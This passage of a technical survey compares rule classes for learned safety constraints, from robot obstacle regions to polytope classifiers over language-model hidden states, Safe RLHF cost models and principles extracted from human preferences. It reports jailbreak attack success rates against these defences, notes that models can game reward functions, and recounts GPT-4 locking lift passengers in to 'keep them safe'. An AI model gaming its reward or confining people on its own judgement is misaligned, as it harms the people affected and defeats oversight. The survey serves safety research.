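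| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates up to 20% of such recordings, though the overlap has dropped noticeably at that level. All four formulas are equally easy to read, and none looks wrong by itself. Someone with a map of the area could draw each region on it and see the difference, but this would be much harder with a formula about 113 joint angles and speeds.

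The readable formula also only approximates the network behind it. The network gives its comparisons different weights and outputs a number between 0 and 1, while the formula either forbids or permits. The paper doesn't measure how often the two disagree, and it has no separate neural constraint for the formula to describe. It therefore provides no evidence of how faithful such descriptions are.

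Even a high rate of agreement could be misleading. On the small grid, the description "nothing is forbidden" agrees with the true rule on 13 of 15 cells, or 87%, but misses both prohibitions. A better test would have a verifier search for a state where the network and the description disagree about what is forbidden. The 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that involve several networks, which makes such comparisons easier to state.

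### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If the robot obeys the formula itself, nobody has to worry about whether the formula describes a network faithfully. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes this argument for machine learning in general, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand, or one whose owner keeps it secret. Many researchers try to explain black boxes with a second, simpler model. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it in place of the original. She concludes that designers should instead build models that people can understand.

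*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial, makes a similar argument from the consequences of errors. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where occasional mistakes matter little. In a high-stakes decision, even one mistake may be unacceptable. The tutorial recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and argues that a black box is probably never necessary for such decisions. In one of its examples, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

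The experiments on temporal logic weaken one premise of this case, that people can find the errors in a model they can read. Siu and colleagues tested three formats, including the decision tree, a standard example of an interpretable model, and people did no better with it than with the others. A designer who chooses a readable rule therefore still has to test whether its readers catch mistakes. The result doesn't favor black-box models, since nobody could have answered the same questions by reading a network's weights.

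A second objection is that a designer cannot show that an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box without cases where the right answer is known. A hospital eventually learns which patients fell ill, but safe demonstrations contain no violations. A rectangle and a neural network could both fit every recording perfectly, and the designer could not tell from the recordings which is more accurate elsewhere. An interpretable class may also be too narrow to represent the true rule, as when boxes are used for a diagonal obstacle.

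People can also check a neural constraint without reading it. They can write down a few requirements they are sure of, such as "never come within half a metre of a person", and have a verifier prove that the network forbids every state that violates them. Someone who knows that (4,2) is an open lift shaft could test a list, a rectangle or a network this way, and the one-rectangle learner's rule would fail. But the requirements themselves must be readable, and they cover only the hazards that somebody thought of.

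## Which rule classes can describe what a language model should not do?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats this as a constrained MDP. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the model is the policy. A prohibition is then a cost on texts, such as answers that help someone commit a crime.

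A list of forbidden states is useless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens, so the learner will almost never see the same text twice. But the evidence is more direct than in robotics, where the learner often has to infer prohibitions from an expert's detours. People can read a harmful answer without anyone acting on it, so they can label it as unsafe or pick the less harmful of two answers.

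### A polytope around safe text

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, called the hidden state. In the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, this list had 1,536 or 4,096 numbers. They borrow CoCoRL's idea that the safe set is convex, but the time needed to compute a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They therefore fit a polytope by training a classifier. If f is the processed hidden state, a text counts as safe when

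φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every facet k from 1 to K

The learner chooses each direction φₖ and threshold ξₖ. In most of the robotics examples the polytope was the forbidden region, but here it is the permitted one. Training minimises two losses, with a margin κ:

for each safe text: Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)

for each unsafe text: max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z)

A safe text must be inside every facet by at least κ, while an unsafe text only has to be outside one facet, z. The algorithm usually picks the facet that the unsafe text violates most, but it reassigns some texts so that they aren't all assigned to a few facets.

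Suppose f had just two numbers, one for threats and one for private information, with thresholds of 2 and 3 and a margin of 1. A safe text at (0, 1) has no loss. An unsafe text at (1, 3.5) is outside the second facet by 0.5, which is less than the margin, so training would tighten that facet.

Each number in a real hidden state responds to many unrelated topics. Chen and colleagues therefore add an encoder that turns the hidden state into 16,384 new numbers, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The rule is linear in these learned features. CoCoRL's guarantee covered only mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour, so it does not extend to this rule, whose fitted polytope can include points far from any observed safe text.

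To enforce the rule, the system checks the hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside the polytope, the system looks for a small change that moves it back inside.

For each model, the researchers trained the polytope on responses to the three most effective of eight attack methods, which disguise harmful requests to get a model to answer them. They tested it on all eight methods and a ninth. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network of about the same size on the same labels and used it to steer the model in the same way. The table gives the average attack success rate and each classifier's accuracy on test examples.

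| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, polytope | Attacks, network | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 13% | 0.3% | 5% | 91% | 97% |
| Ministral-8B | 56% | 3% | 41% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28% | 12% | 16% | 84% | 88% |

The polytope changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test by at most 0.1 points. But steering made Ministral's output incoherent under many of the attacks, which may partly explain its low attack rate. All three models are small and old by current standards.

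The network was more accurate on every model but stopped fewer attacks. The labels determine only how a classifier should treat the examples. Steering moves the hidden state to a new point, and two classifiers that agree on the examples can disagree about whether that point is safe.

### What the facets respond to

Chen and colleagues also trained polytopes on BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 examples that people have labelled for 14 categories of harm. They trained only on labels of whether each example was safe, then measured how strongly violations of each of the 50 facets were associated with each category. A single facet could be strongly associated with eight categories without the encoder, but strong associations were more often limited to one category with it.

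They also hid individual words in examples about child abuse to see which facets changed. One facet reacted mainly to kidnapping and another mainly to bullying. These are selected examples, and many other facets rarely became active in training.

The number of facets depends heavily on the fitting method, so they can't simply be read as a list of separate prohibitions that the learner has discovered. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, fitted a separate polytope to each category. On Qwen2-1.5B with random starting directions, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25, and in some categories the extra planes mostly duplicated existing ones. When the researchers first trained the encoder to reconstruct the hidden states, two planes were best in 10 of the 14 categories, though sometimes with lower accuracy. On the newer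 Qwen3.5-9B, two were best in 12.

The boundaries can also be curved. Uehara and colleagues trained three classifiers with differently shaped boundaries on all the categories together, each with 36 constraints. The polytope was right 94.0% of the time, the set of cylinders 95.0% and the set of cones 95.6%. The polytope wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe examples and missed 5.2% of unsafe ones, while the cylinders flagged 1.7% and missed 8.3%. The cylinders were therefore much more permissive than the polytope, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

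A person can see which facet a text violates and look up other texts that violate it, which most neural networks do not allow, but no one can directly interpret a direction among 16,384 learned features. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with directions that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Across two models and five traits, many different directions had the same effect, so the effect alone was not enough to determine what a direction represents.

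### New kinds of request

The polytope worked on two of the three models against an attack method that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. It reduced the method's success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral. On Qwen2 the rate stayed at 100%, although none of the other eight methods succeeded more than 1.4% of the time.

Results for similar classifiers are worse. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes, simple classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's hidden states. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data and fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. The paper attributes the drop to the probes learning superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

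*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) distinguishes transfer to new models from transfer to new requests. In all four model families tested, a linear probe trained on one model worked about as well on two later models derived from it. The probes transferred less well to new requests. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. In the notation above, φ may be reusable when ξ is not.

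A badly placed boundary can reduce helpfulness more than it improves safety. Uehara and colleagues tested a polytope on 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### A learned cost for every answer

A second option is to let a neural network score the text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Ordinary RLHF uses one reward for everything people like, while Safe RLHF learns a reward r for helpfulness and a separate cost c for harm.

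*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how the cost model learns. People compare two answers to a request x and also label each as safe or unsafe. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer and y₂ the safer one, and let s be 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ c(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term makes the more harmful answer cost more. The other two make unsafe answers cost more than zero and safe answers less.

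From comparisons alone, a learner could infer which of two answers was worse, but not whether either was forbidden. Both answers respond to the same request, so adding the same number to the cost of every answer to that request leaves the first term unchanged. The labels are needed to set the zero point that separates forbidden answers from permitted ones.

Safe RLHF then trains the language model under a soft constraint, with a multiplier on the cost that rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low. This constraint has an extra weakness because costs can now be negative. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one answer costs 50, the average is −0.49, so the model satisfies a limit of zero despite one very harmful answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines each pair of request and answer as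 safe only if its own cost is zero or less.

Later methods have kept a learned network as the rule and mostly changed how they enforce the cost constraint on the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the constraint with high probability, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during generation.

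Any guarantee these methods give applies to the cost the network assigns, which may differ from the harm an answer does. For example, the 2025 paper on high-confidence constraints plots the harmfulness of answers as scored by its own cost model, with zero as the dividing line. If that model is wrong about some kind of request, the error won't be visible in the plot.

Many cost functions fit the same judgements, because the loss constrains the network only at answers that people have judged. Results from Chen and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters, although their comparison networks classify hidden states rather than score whole answers. When they trained a deeper network five times with different random seeds, its accuracy on Qwen2 averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but the success rate of one attack averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

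New requests are a particular concern because training pushes the language model toward answers with high reward and low cost, and some of these may be harmful answers whose cost the cost model underestimates. Chen and colleagues similarly note that models can learn to game their reward functions.

A reader can check a cost model only by trying examples. Verifiers offer little help, since cost models are usually language models with billions of parameters, and nobody has a formula for "every request that asks for something harmful". Mistakes are also hard to fix. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that deep models generalise best, but that editing one to correct an error can damage other things it has learned. Simpler models that compare a case with stored examples are easier to correct but generalise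 less well.

### Extracting principles from judgements

A third option is to write the rule in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start from people's choices between pairs of answers and look for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. The algorithm has five steps:

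1. Show a language model a pair of answers and the person's choice, and ask it to propose principles that would explain the choice.
2. Group similar principles into clusters.
3. Keep one principle from each cluster at random.
4. Ask a language model which answer each principle favours in each pair, or whether it is irrelevant, and compare the results with people's choices.
5. Discard principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keep the n with the most correct votes minus incorrect ones.

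Testing is essential. When Findeis and colleagues left out steps 4 and 5, performance fell on every dataset.

The method finds whatever people prefer, in style as well as safety. In a first test, the hidden rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The extracted principles often closely matched these rules.

Real judgements are harder to test because a language model already shares many human preferences and can guess the answers without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed people's choices. Given principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the choices in another 65, compared with 27% without the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

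Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran a larger test with three datasets and six language models. The principles reproduced 64.5% of choices in new pairs, against 50% for guessing. An improved method, which rewrites weak principles using cases where they fail, reached 65.5%. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

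Very different constitutions can fit people's choices about equally well. On one dataset, principles from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of new choices and principles from GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0%. The DeepSeek list included understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the GPT-4o mini list included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. We can't conclude from these scores that either list is the reason for people's choices, and Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with those choices.

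There is little evidence on whether principles carry over to new kinds of request, because these tests mostly use new pairs from the same dataset. But principles carry over poorly between people. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions for two individual users and for two groups of people from different regions, and each constitution fitted its own user or group much better than the other one.

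Readable rules make faults easier to find. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", and it agreed with about 57% of choices in two large datasets. Nobody would set this as a goal, so a reader can quickly spot the principle and delete it, but a cost or reward network could contain the same bias without anyone noticing.

### One principle, several readings

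A written principle has to be applied before it forbids anything. If a language model M applies it, the rule is a function J_M(P, y), which takes a principle P and an answer y and returns a verdict. Replacing M can change what is forbidden even if P stays the same, and a reader sees only P. The rule class therefore consists of all the functions of y that M can implement when given a short text P.

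Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models both classified a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement between models but not all of it. With the improved principles, agreement between models was only slightly higher, at 73%.

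A list of principles also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole constitution with a simple majority vote of the principles. The two agreed on 73% of pairs, or 78% with the improved principles. The vote is easier to check because anyone can recount it, and with the improved principles it was only about one point less accurate. A decision tree would need at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves to reproduce a majority vote of 31 principles exactly, although it would look just as transparent.

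Principles about harm are no clearer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) asked five language models whether answers from real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases.

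In another of their examples, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. After hearing of a virus lockdown, it locked two passengers in the lift to keep them safe. Someone who had read the law beforehand would probably not have predicted this.

Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement about how to apply it. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. He et al. used a language model to revise it to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them. Disagreement between twelve ways of reading the rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 is complete agreement. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but it's debatable whether it "opposes" torture.

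The revision also changed the rule from a duty into a prohibition. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but an answer that describes torture neutrally might break the original rule and satisfy the revision. Agreement between readers therefore doesn't prove that they understood the rule as its author intended.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the handling of conflicts more explicit. It turns a constitution and other sources into separate items, has a language model grade each answer on every item, and gives the items weights that people can see and adjust. The grades still depend on how the model interprets each item.

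*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests supplementing principles with cases that people have decided, drawn from varied contexts and cultures. Each case would rule out interpretations of the principle that give a different verdict, much as a demonstration removes rules from a consistent set. People could also give the same cases to a new model before it replaces the old one, to check whether it interprets the principle the same way.
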